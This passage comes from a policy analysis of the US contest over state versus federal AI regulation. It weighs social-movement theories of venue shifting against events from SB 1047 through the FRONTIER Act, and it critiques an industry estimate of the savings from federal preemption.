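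### What each side would accept

Schruers told the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants rules companies can follow in all 50 states. He worries that states will define AI products differently and that smaller businesses will leave states where compliance is too hard. A federal floor would solve those problems only if it were strong enough that few states wanted to exceed it. Butler's plan could have that effect, so he and Schruers are closer than their arguments over state power suggest. They would still disagree about how strict the common standard should be and whether a state could respond first when a new danger appeared.

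The floor would be better for Fiefia than the July version, though it would still change his bill. HB 286, which he plans to reintroduce in 2027, had a 15-day deadline for incident reports, which the floor would replace with 72 hours. The bill's protections for children who use chatbots would probably survive under either version, because the savings clause and a floor both leave room for them. Fiefia regards catastrophic risk as a federal matter, so he could accept a strict federal deadline more easily than a ban on state rules about children or fraud.

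Some critics of the June draft moved toward the sponsors after the July rewrite. On Capitol Releases, Trahan's office reported that Public Knowledge had come out in support. The office also quoted another supporter there, Nat Purser, who called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and cited its narrower preemption and its audits. An office promoting a bill selects favorable comments, but Public Knowledge's change of position is evidence that the concessions worked. Amendments could also meet ARI's remaining objections by adding an end date, tightening definitions and delaying preemption until the federal system was running. CCIA was not among the nine organizations whose praise Trahan's office published in late July.

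The leading AI companies have more reason than most businesses to want a federal law, since the duties would fall mainly on them. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as the companies the June draft's thresholds would cover. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The companies promised to use external auditors in the White House accord later that month, which fits his description.

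OpenAI went further on September 9 and called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. The federal bills it had backed in its 2024 letter against SB 1047 contained no such rules. The call does not settle whether OpenAI would accept federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed, because a company can want binding federal rules and still want them to replace state laws.

### The elections and the end of the Congress

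Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they will control which bills reach a vote. A bill that only removes state powers, like the 2025 moratorium, is very unlikely to pass the new House.

The state results matter as much. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass AI laws, which would make a national standard more valuable to companies that operate nationwide. Safety advocates can wait longer than before, because state laws stay in force while Congress argues. But waiting leaves them without the licensed assessors and emergency powers that only the federal bill offers.

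In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data center near their home may have no opinion on preemption. Fiefia's result is more specific evidence. He beat a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote in a Republican primary in June, four months after the White House attacked his AI bill. The attack evidently did not end his career, though other local issues may explain his margin.

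Trahan released her proposal for a federal floor 16 days after the election. The timing suggests that she was using her party's stronger position, though critics in her party had been pressing her on preemption since June. House Democratic leaders were also preparing a separate AI agenda when she and Obernolte published the first draft, and a floor makes her bill easier to fit into that agenda.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a December floor vote on a bill combining it with other parts of the June draft. By December 1 he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Members were again trying to add AI provisions to the annual defense bill, but the ones Lau and colleagues describe would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and leave state AI laws alone.

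Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless H.R. 9925 became law by early January, Trahan would have to reintroduce it. She could probably get federal minimum standards through the new House without Obernolte, but she would still need at least four Republican senators. Trump, who wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard, would then have to decide whether to sign a law that let California and New York keep stricter rules.

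## How well the record fits the six predictions

The table lists the main moves of both sides, including the times when a side lost and stayed where it was.

| Date | Who moved | From where to where | What came just before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute | Starts in Congress | AI bills in several states, then Colorado's AI Act | House Republicans take up the idea in May 2025 |
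| February 2024 | Wiener and the sponsors of SB 1047 | Start in California's legislature | Biden's executive order on AI safety | Newsom vetoes the bill in September |
| May 2025 | House Republicans and technology firms | State capitols to Congress (budget bill) | Republican election wins in November 2024 | Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| May–June 2025 | State officials, unions, charities and safety advocates | State capitols and elsewhere to Congress | Publication of the moratorium | They defeat it |
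| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and other investors | Congress to elections | The Senate vote of July 1 | Leading the Future |
| After August 2025 | Former members of Congress who favor stricter rules | Congress to elections | Launch of Leading the Future | Public First |
| September 2025 | Wiener | Stays in California | The SB 1047 veto a year earlier | Newsom signs SB 53 |
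| November 2025 | Scalise and Trump | Stay in Congress (defense bill) | The Senate vote; SB 53 | Leaders drop the idea in December |
| November–December 2025 | The White House | Congress to the presidency and agencies | The Senate vote; trouble over the defense bill | Order 14365; no ruling against a state law |
| February 2026 | The White House | Washington to Utah's legislature | HB 286 clears a committee | Fiefia withdraws the bill |
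| March 2026 | The White House | The presidency back to Congress | The December order | No statute by December |
| June–July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan, with safety groups bargaining | To Congress | The White House framework | FRONTIER Act pending |
| July–September 2026 | Legislators in Illinois and California | Stay in the states | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 315 and SB 813 |
| November 2026 | Trahan | Stays in Congress | Democratic election wins | Outline with floor preemption |

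### Defeat in one venue leads to a move to another: partly fits

Four defeats give this prediction a fair test: Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the Senate vote against the moratorium, the failure to get preemption into the defense bill, and the withdrawal of HB 286 in Utah. After the veto and the withdrawal, the losers stayed in the same venue. Wiener introduced SB 53 in the California legislature, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah in 2027. State legislators have few other venues, but the groups behind SB 1047 had alternatives and also promised to keep working in California.

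The preemption coalition behaved more as scholars would expect. Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding grants. Within another five weeks, investors had set up Leading the Future to spend on elections. In December, Trump signed his order, which threatened to withhold the same broadband money that Ted Cruz had tried to use in June. The use of the same money is the best evidence that the order was a substitute for the defeated provision.

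The order came after two losses in Congress, but only the Senate vote can have prompted it. The White House was already circulating a draft in November, before the attempt to use the defense bill failed. Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, counted at least three initiatives in Congress alongside the draft order. The defense bill's failure may still have affected when Trump signed the order.

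I would count the order as a shift of emphasis, because for about three months the White House relied mainly on lawsuits and funding threats before it sent Congress a framework. A skeptic could still say that the prediction fails altogether, because a shift means putting less effort into the old venue, and the preemption coalition added venues without giving any up. It never left Congress, and in the order itself Trump told his advisers to draft a federal statute.

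SB 1047 is a different kind of hard case, because Wiener introduced it when safety advocates had suffered no federal defeat and Biden's order was still in force. The prediction is about what losers do, so the bill doesn't contradict it, but defeat doesn't explain how the state campaign began.

### The opponent follows into the new venue: partly fits

The clearest case is in elections, because the opposing group did not exist beforehand. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, co-founded Public First to counter the influence of Leading the Future, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Leading the Future*.

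The White House also followed safety legislation to Utah, where it has no formal role in the legislature. It wrote to the state's Senate majority leader only after a frontier AI bill had begun to advance.

Other cases are weaker. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that Meta was funding a California super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money. This may not show Meta following the advocates to their best state, because technology companies had worked in Sacramento for years and trade groups were fighting SB 1047 within weeks of its introduction.

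Safety advocates' work in Congress is also hard to classify. They went there in 2025 to defend state laws, as the prediction says they should. However, Carson, who led one of the groups, had been a congressman, so Congress was a familiar venue. By 2026 they also wanted things that only Congress could provide, such as federally licensed assessors and a power to suspend dangerous models, so they were no longer just following their opponents.

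The main objection to even a partial fit is that the preemption coalition responded to state laws by opening a fight at the federal level, which is one of the outcomes that should count as failure. But the coalition also fought in the states. The trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May.

### Each side picks venues where its allies hold power: fits

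First moves are the best test here, and SB 1047 fits the prediction. Democrats held the governorship and large legislative majorities in California before Wiener wrote his outline, so an observer could have identified the allies in advance. The states that later enacted frontier safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures.

The preemption coalition's choice of Washington is poor evidence, because only federal law can override state law. The coalition's timing is more informative. Thierer proposed a moratorium to a congressional committee in June 2024, when each party controlled one chamber, and no bill followed. He proposed it again in April 2025, after Republicans had won both chambers, and a House committee published its own version within six weeks. When the coalition then ran short of votes in the Senate, its next major step was an executive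 order from a sympathetic president, which didn't require a vote in Congress.

However, party is an unreliable guide to who is an ally on AI. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after eight California Democrats in Congress urged him to. A House committee in Utah's Republican legislature approved HB 286 without dissent. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that Texas and West Virginia passed AI laws in 2025. Safety advocates bargained over the June 2026 draft while Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The prediction could never fail if we explained each of these cases by finding an ally after the fact.

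The prediction still fits because the largest investments went where party control gave the best odds. It will face a harder test in 2027, when Democrats will run both chambers. If the prediction is right, the preemption coalition will put less effort into Congress and more into agencies, courts and the White House, and safety advocates will do the reverse. The advocates will find some organized support in Congress, since House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, as Lau and colleagues report. A large new campaign by the coalition for a preemption bill in the new Congress would count against the prediction.

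### The threatened side mobilizes more than the winner: fails

The number of state AI bills jumped before May 2025, not after, as it should have if the moratorium had prompted the states to act. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, puts the total below 200 in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law.

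Most of the 2025 bills must have predated the moratorium. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists an article he wrote with Kevin Frazier, "1,000 AI Bills", dated May 9, 2025, before the House committee had published the moratorium text. If they counted bills roughly as MultiState did, about five-sixths of the year's bills already existed by then.

Brennen found slightly fewer new AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The count shows no surge, but it is not good evidence of a retreat either, because four legislatures were out of session.

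Open letters don't show growth. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium in spring 2025, 36 opposed preemption that November, and 26 signed the September 2026 letter. The requests differed, and no vote was imminent in September 2026, so the decline may mean little. Membership figures for the safety groups would be a better measure, but no dated series seems to be public.

Campaign money is the best evidence for the prediction, since the losing side appears to have mobilized first and the winning side only once it was threatened. The moratorium's backers lost on July 1, 2025, and the election fund Leading the Future launched in August. Fortune (2025) reports that two of the forces behind the fund, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, whose president was a donor, had supported the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents organized their own fund only after Leading the Future launched.

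The prediction is that losers grow faster than winners, but Public First, which was on the side that had won in the Senate, later spent on the midterms on a similar scale to Leading the Future. Both groups started from nothing. We could make the prediction fit by calling each side threatened whenever it spends, but then no pattern of spending could contradict it.

Spending is also a poor measure of how many people joined. Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs, received $20 million from Anthropic alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Unlike the gun control groups that Laschever and Meyer studied, both sides in the AI conflict have rich donors, so neither has to wait for an alarming event to hire staff.

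### No win is final while other venues stay open: fits

Every major win since 2023 drew a serious challenge within about a year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. The FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause would displace SB 53, appeared in July 2026. The defeat of the moratorium led to the defense bill and the order within six months.

Two months after the Senate vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that preemption might return "in a new guise", partly because the White House had already endorsed a milder version. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026) treats the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium but argues that the debate revealed lasting pressure to centralize authority.

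The theory's weak point is its explanation that conflicts last because the loser can go to another venue. Several of these wins were reversed in the venue that produced them. Trump revoked Biden's order with an order of his own. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act, although federal lawsuits were pending at the time. California passed a second bill after the governor vetoed the first. Similar reversals could have happened in a country with a single legislature.

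Challenges to frontier safety laws have also been less direct than one might expect. None of the Justice Department's known interventions concerns such a law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is a serious challenge to SB 53, but the Act is only a bill.

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the annual audits required by Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028, and California's AI auditors have until 2029 to register with the state. A company that opposes the Illinois rule therefore has more than a year to lobby or sue before it must hire an auditor.

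### A ban in advance can provoke the mobilization it was meant to prevent: partly fits

The moratorium came "in advance" of state frontier safety laws but after many other state AI laws. Thierer first asked Congress to limit state AI rules in January 2024, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047, and no state had a frontier safety law when the House passed the moratorium in May 2025. In that respect, the campaign resembled the early bans on same-sex marriage. But states had enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, and supporters of preemption cited several state bills by name, so for AI law in general, the moratorium was an ordinary reaction to the other side's success.

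The two movements also had different priorities beforehand. Gay rights organizations had given marriage low priority until their opponents campaigned against it, while AI safety advocates had already taken SB 1047 to a governor's desk. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, during the fight over the moratorium, and Newsom's experts published the recommendations behind SB 53 the same month. But both responded to a policy problem that the states were studying anyway, and nothing in the record suggests that the moratorium produced either.

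The ban did draw opposition from people whose main concern was not AI safety, including 17 Republican governors, unions and religious groups. Conservative organizations have kept up the opposition since. The Institute for Family Studies disputes the administration's portrayal of state regulation as out of control, counting only 26 laws from 2025 that directly regulated AI companies.

I don't think these allies are enough to confirm the claim, even though it is only that a ban *can* provoke people. Officials nearly always oppose measures that take away their own powers. The theory's more interesting claim is that a ban makes people take up the cause it forbids, and the evidence for that is thin. The best candidate is Fiefia, a Republican whose frontier safety bill came before a Utah committee weeks after Trump's order. But he says he acted because Congress had not, a reason that would have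 applied even if nobody had proposed a ban.

### Are these two movements?

All six predictions come from research on social movements, and it is debatable whether either side is one. A June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) from Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized" and an AI safety movement as still to come. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Ahmed and colleagues that calls AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs, methods and, in this case, funders.

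The blog Astral Codex Ten, telling the story of SB 1047 from its supporters' side, repeats a description of the youth group Encode Justice as a mass movement of a thousand young people. A thousand committed volunteers can help pass a bill, but there is some reason to doubt that they amount to a mass movement, since the March for Women's Lives drew more than a million people in 2004.

Some sympathizers think AI safety should not become a mass movement. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that the field's demands and ideas can't hold a large audience, and that a movement's goals are hard to change once supporters have committed to them. Others see a possible route to a larger following. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests learning from climate campaigners, who tied a distant danger to immediate harms such as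 traffic pollution.

The preemption coalition looks even less like a movement. Companies, investors and trade groups did most of the lobbying, and political scientists would usually call these interest groups. *Effective accelerationism*, an online philosophy that urges faster technological progress, does have a name, followers and what The Independent calls a recruitment pitch.

The best reply is Goldstone's *More social movements or fewer?* (2004), which argues that the boundary between movements and conventional politics is "fuzzy and permeable" and that the same people often protest, lobby and run for office. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol, held demonstrations but also won prohibition laws by referendum in one state after another, which helped make national prohibition possible. By that standard, a campaign that works through bill sponsors and state legislatures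 can still be a movement.

Goldstone's argument works better for some of the predictions than for others. A trade group that loses a vote can look for another venue, follow its opponents and seek out friendly officials just as well as a mass movement can. But the two predictions about mobilization assume a public that can become angry and join, which is probably why they fit the record less well.

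It is also somewhat unclear which side is the countermovement. Dorf and Tarrow define a movement as people who want to change the legal or social status quo, and a countermovement as people who want to preserve it or roll back recent changes. In Sacramento, safety advocates wanted change, but in Congress in 2025 the preemption coalition sought a new law while the advocates defended the states' existing powers. The usual labels still apply if preemption is treated as a rollback of recent state laws, but that works better for Colorado's act than for frontier laws that did not exist yet.

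### Are they each other's main opponents?

The biggest problem with describing this as a duel is that safety advocates were a small part of the coalition that defeated the moratorium. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI divides the concerns of AI's critics into acute harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and existential or long-term risks. She says the current wave of state policy is about the acute harms. Someone who opposed the moratorium to protect children online might have no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

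Opinion about AI also falls into more than two camps, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues. Tech Policy Press separates those who fear an existential catastrophe from skeptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject both the promised revolution and the predicted apocalypse. Such a skeptic could support a state law on biased hiring software and consider SB 1047 a waste of time.

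The laboratories' motives are also hard to read. Anthropic has paid for the campaign for stricter rules. OpenAI supported the moratorium, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, yet the company called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Companies like these may be fighting over which rules will suit their own business, and outsiders could mistake their rivalry for a conflict of principle.

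Still, the two sides treat each other as adversaries. During the fight over SB 1047, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* attacked the "AI Safety movement" and listed its billionaire funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that industry-backed super PACs call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Each side also has an election fund largely to offset the other's.

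The premise holds for elections and for bills on frontier models, where the two sides face each other directly, but it holds poorly for the broader fight over preemption. In his order, Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which civil rights and consumer groups had more reason to defend than safety advocates did. Any prediction that relies on the 2025 moratorium vote is therefore tested against the behavior of state officials and a broad alliance in which safety advocates were one member.

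### Responses or coincidences of the calendar?

Much of the apparent back-and-forth follows the legislative and election calendars. State legislatures pass most of their laws in the first half of the year. Congress finishes a defense bill every December. Investors who want to influence midterm elections need to start raising money the year before, so Leading the Future might well have appeared in August 2025 even if the Senate had kept the moratorium. Its founders were also copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had done well in 2024.

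Both sides could also have been reacting to the same outside events rather than to each other. State lawmaking was accelerating before most of these moves, and in February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) already placed the states "at the vanguard of American AI law". Legislators worried about a fast-moving technology had reason to act without being provoked by an opponent.

However, many of the moves were explicit responses to specific bills, laws or arguments. The White House letter to Utah was about one bill. Thierer cited Colorado's act and SB 1047 when he proposed the moratorium. According to a 2025 press report, *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, OpenAI also cited SB 1047 when it lobbied for one. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a state senator answered Frazier and Thierer by name and objected that they had ignored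 states' rights.

People can name an opponent to justify something they already wanted to do, so these statements don't prove that one move caused another. Thierer, for example, was asking for preemption before he could cite SB 1047. But the statements together make pure coincidence hard to believe. The most plausible reading is that each side chose its targets and arguments in response to the other, while the political calendar largely determined when it could act on them.

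### Scholarship on AI and social movements

Few scholars have applied social movement theory to AI politics, and no published study appears to have tested Meyer and Staggenborg's account on the fight over state AI laws.

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) studies researchers, engineers and campaigners who try to influence how AI develops. It defines activism broadly enough to include boycotts, strikes and submissions to government inquiries, so the term would cover most of what the supporters of SB 1047 did. The paper came out before any of the laws at issue existed.

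*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects cases in which people demanded accountability for AI and met resistance. In one, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a 2018 petition against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. A theory about moving between public institutions is less relevant to a case like this, because the employees were pressing a company that could give in without asking a legislature.

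Two other papers borrow ideas from research on movements. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) uses the concept of a framing contest, in which activists and their adversaries fight over how the public understands an issue, sometimes by discrediting the other side through its most extreme members. The "doomer" label is an example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of AI catastrophe tend to leave out social conflict. It presents, as speculation, a future in which entrepreneurs and people who have come to depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend the technology politically. Such a bloc would resemble a countermovement.

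Sociologists have shown more interest in AI as a tool for campaigners. Paxton's *Call for Papers* (2025) announced a special issue of *Social Movement Studies* on how activists can use generative AI. Legal scholars have written more directly about the dispute over state laws. Rubenstein presents *Federalism & Algorithms* as the first study of "AI federalism", and Hung writes about the moratorium itself. They ask how authority over AI should be divided between Washington and the states, whereas a movement scholar would want to know why each side chose the venues it did.

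## Other explanations: business lobbying, party control and beliefs about federalism

Technology firms might have asked Congress to override state AI laws even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety. Their trade groups routinely oppose costly rules, and in 2025 the party friendlier to them took control of Congress and the White House. Some people also sincerely believe that AI regulation belongs at a particular level of government. Each of these explains part of the record, and none requires treating the two sides as a movement and a countermovement.

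### Firms looking for a friendlier government

A firm that faces a costly rule can look for another government with the power to override it, regardless of who wrote the rule or why. The young drone industry is one example. In *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries’ Venue Shifting*, Yue and Wang (2023) studied how four drone trade associations lobbied the 50 states from 2013 to 2019. Cities and counties had begun to ban drones over parks, schools and private property, and Yue and Wang found 797 local bans in 27 states. By 2019, 16 states had fully or partly overruled local drone rules.

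For each state and year, Yue and Wang compared the number of local bans in the previous year with the number of lobbyists the associations hired to influence the state government. Cities don't adopt bans at random, so they weighted their data by how windy each state was. Wind makes drone accidents, and therefore bans, more likely, but it gives associations no other reason to hire lobbyists.

The associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local bans, especially if the state voted much more Republican than the places with bans. In those states, an increase from no bans to five went with about 0.3 more lobbyists. In states that voted less Republican than the places with bans, the number of lobbyists fell slightly as bans increased. The associations also lobbied harder in states that had already overruled cities on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy. States with more of the associations'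 lobbyists were more likely to overrule local drone rules.

The fight over state AI laws looks similar. California and New York vote Democratic, and Republicans have controlled the White House and Congress since January 2025, so these states and the federal government were far apart politically when the industry asked for a moratorium. Adam Thierer's appeal to the 1998 ban on internet taxes also resembles the associations' interest in e-cigarettes, since he and the associations both looked for a government that had already overruled a lower one for another new industry.

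However, the drone study covers moves from cities to states, not from states to Washington. A state can usually take powers away from its cities with an ordinary law, but a bill to preempt state laws normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. The estimated effects are also small, and the associations lobbied in only 14 states. More importantly, Yue and Wang's measure of distance rises only when the state is more Republican than the places with bans, so they can't show whether an industry seeks a government that differs from the one restricting it or just a Republican one.

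Yue and Wang also point out that an industry's popularity affects its chances. By 2020, more than 90 percent of states had laws that helped ride-sharing companies override local rules, but only 13 percent of states with fracking had similar laws for that industry. AI may be closer to fracking in this respect. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites an October survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. That could help explain why the AI industry lost in 2025 even though Congress was friendly to it.

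If firms care mainly about cost, they should oppose state laws that are expensive to comply with and accept cheaper ones, regardless of who gets credit for them. Several have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over Illinois's frontier law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts. A countermovement trying to reverse the other side's victories would be unlikely to help write new laws. CCIA asked for a veto of Connecticut's SB 5, a broad consumer law that would affect many more companies than Illinois's.

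Compliance costs are a poorer explanation for the White House's attack on Utah's HB 286, which mostly repeated duties that large developers already had in California. They also don't directly explain why groups with no AI product to sell want preemption. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* backed the 2025 moratorium, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, organized the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). Advocacy groups can have business donors, so their support is only weak evidence of conviction. But lobbying by firms explains at most one side of the conflict, because the nonprofits behind SB 1047 had no compliance costs to avoid.

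### Groups going where their party governs

Another possibility is that groups lobby wherever their allies hold office. Political scientists have tested this with more than a million entries from federal lobbying reports for 2008 to 2016. Each entry recorded whether a lobbyist approached Congress, the executive branch or both about an issue in a given quarter. The researchers compared each group's estimated political position with those of the president and the majority in each chamber.

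Groups favored the branch closer to their own views. When a group's ideological distance from Congress grew substantially relative to its distance from the president, it became 5.5 percentage points less likely to lobby Congress alone. When different parties controlled the House and Senate, lobbying of Congress alone fell by 2.3 points and lobbying of the executive branch alone rose by 1.3 points.

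Resources mattered much more. A comparably large increase in the number of lobbyists a group assigned to an issue raised its chance of lobbying both branches by more than 30 percentage points. This fits the preemption coalition, which had the resources to pursue an executive order while still lobbying Congress. But the data cover only the two federal branches, so they can't show when a group prefers a state capitol or a court.

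Groups also choose venues that are active on their issue. *Shopping in the political arena* surveyed people who lobbied on charter schools in three states. They cared whether lawmakers agreed with them, but most were also drawn to any venue that was actively working on the issue. AI lobbyists may therefore gather in Congress as much because its committees are working on AI as because the committee chairs agree with them.

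Party control explains the behavior of lobbyists better than that of officeholders. The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium, Fiefia in Utah and the California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047 all went against powerful members of their own party. Each defended the level of government where they worked. Not all officeholders did so, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Rand Paul sided with the states.

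The industry's own figures show that Republican-controlled states also pass AI laws. By the cutoff date of the table that accompanies CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Texas had enacted 12 AI laws that year, and North Dakota and Utah had enacted 10 each, all under Republican control. New York had enacted five and California three. The table doesn't measure how strict the laws are, and some barely affect companies. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* lists one Texas law that requires AI training for certain state employees and another that requires an inventory of the state's AI systems.

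### The case for one national rule

People can want Congress to decide because of their beliefs about federalism, regardless of their party or whether they work for a technology company. One reason is that AI is an interstate product. If California makes a developer change a model that people use nationwide, users in other states get the changed model too but can't vote out the legislators responsible. In his 2025 congressional testimony, Thierer cited several articles on this theme, including one by Kevin Frazier on the limits of states as laboratories for AI policy and one that Andreessen Horowitz published on the Commerce Clause.

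Another reason is the cost of complying with many laws at once. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, describes a consulting firm that needs one certified AI tool for California and another for New York. Its employees in the two states might be unable to work together on the same tool. Large firms can spread such costs over many customers, so small firms would be hurt most.

National security is the third reason. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity and its allies told Congress that differing state rules threatened it, and asked for temporary preemption of "certain" state AI laws while Congress wrote a lasting framework. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto argued that a patchwork would slow the United States in its race with China, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

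The interstate argument is strong because it holds whether the rules are strict or lax. But it supports a demanding federal law as well as a light one, and it doesn't show that having no rules is better than having several. The cost argument depends on how much state laws conflict. Wagener assumes that each state will pass two or three AI laws a year and that every one will conflict with at least one other state's law, but he doesn't count actual conflicts. The main frontier laws are close to a counterexample, because a developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for most incidents by reporting within 72 hours.

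### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He calculated $39 billion of it as follows:

1. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services, such as consulting and accounting.
2. Workers who use AI are about 15 percent more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
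3. Preemption increases the use of AI at these firms by 20 percent, which raises their productivity by 3 percent (20 percent of 15 percent).
4. Competition makes the firms pass the whole gain on, so the government saves 3 percent of $1.3 trillion.

He offers no evidence for the figure of 20 percent, on which the result depends.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. Federal revenue averages 17.3 percent of output, so the government would collect about $114 billion more in 2035. Smaller gains in earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

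The forecast covers what AI will add to the economy, but Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His calculation makes sense only if AI would add nothing to output with state laws in place. He doesn't believe that, since he writes that without preemption the use of AI would likely "slow significantly". If preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain, roughly in line with his assumption about professional services, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, though even that figure is a guess. He also leaves out the cost of harms that the state laws would have prevented.

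Wagener used the lowest of the four economic forecasts he compared, but the choice of forecast determines most of the result. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had estimated savings of up to $269 billion by using a Goldman Sachs forecast of AI's total effect and again crediting all of it to preemption. The expected revenue rose from $204 billion in that estimate to $561 billion in the later one, without any new evidence about what state laws cost. CFO Dive noted that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, which would benefit from preemption. That interest is a reason to check the arithmetic, which doesn't support the headline figure.

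### How many state bills concern frontier safety

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data that the National Conference of State Legislatures had updated on July 10. The 131 laws therefore don't include SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which governors signed later that year.

Few of the 1,134 bills CCIA counted dealt with the subject either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 state bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It classified 2.9 percent of them under frontier and foundation models and 5.4 percent under AI safety. Even if all the safety bills concerned catastrophes, which some may not have, the two categories would amount to roughly 20 bills, or about 2 percent of CCIA's total. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared just three state bills on frontier AI, including California's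 and New York's.

Most of the other bills were narrower or less demanding than "AI regulation" suggests. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, agreed in *What's up with the States?* that the figure of 1,000 bills was accurate but thought the vast majority deserved little attention. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes his view that only a few dozen were substantive regulation. Others created task forces or provided funding. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only 20 of the 210 bills in its count had passed, while the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* counted 276 enacted bills by including measures such as state budgets that pay for AI research.

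The frontier laws matter even though there are few of them, because a single strict law in California can affect every leading developer. But their small number weakens the link between the patchwork complaint and frontier safety. Someone worried about a thousand conflicting bills could ask Congress to standardize the rules on hiring software or chatbots and leave SB 53 alone.

### The case for state rules

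Defenders of state authority point first to Congress's record. In an article on the New York State Senate's website, a state senator argued that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law, rather than one coherent federal law. The senator also doubted that regulation would hand victory to China, which regulates AI more at the national level than the United States does.

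The speakers at the December 2026 panel partly shared this pessimism. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of EPIC didn't expect one, as Keith reported. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, anyone who wants binding rules in 2027 has to look to the states.

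States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy." He said Utah's legislators were still working out how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. Utah and Congress could see how well Illinois's audits work. A failed state experiment also affects fewer people than a failed national one, unless companies apply the state's rule nationwide.

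This argument partly conflicts with the reply to the patchwork complaint. Nearly identical state laws are easy for companies to comply with, but comparing them teaches little, and laws that differ enough to be informative impose more of the costs that CCIA describes. Butler's proposal that Congress match the strongest state protections would provide both benefits in turn, because states would experiment first and Congress would then adopt what works. The proposal requires Congress to act eventually and to recognize the best state law when it does.

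Speed is a clearer advantage, since a state legislature can respond to a new danger within one session. But a state can also move too quickly, and its mistakes can affect users elsewhere.

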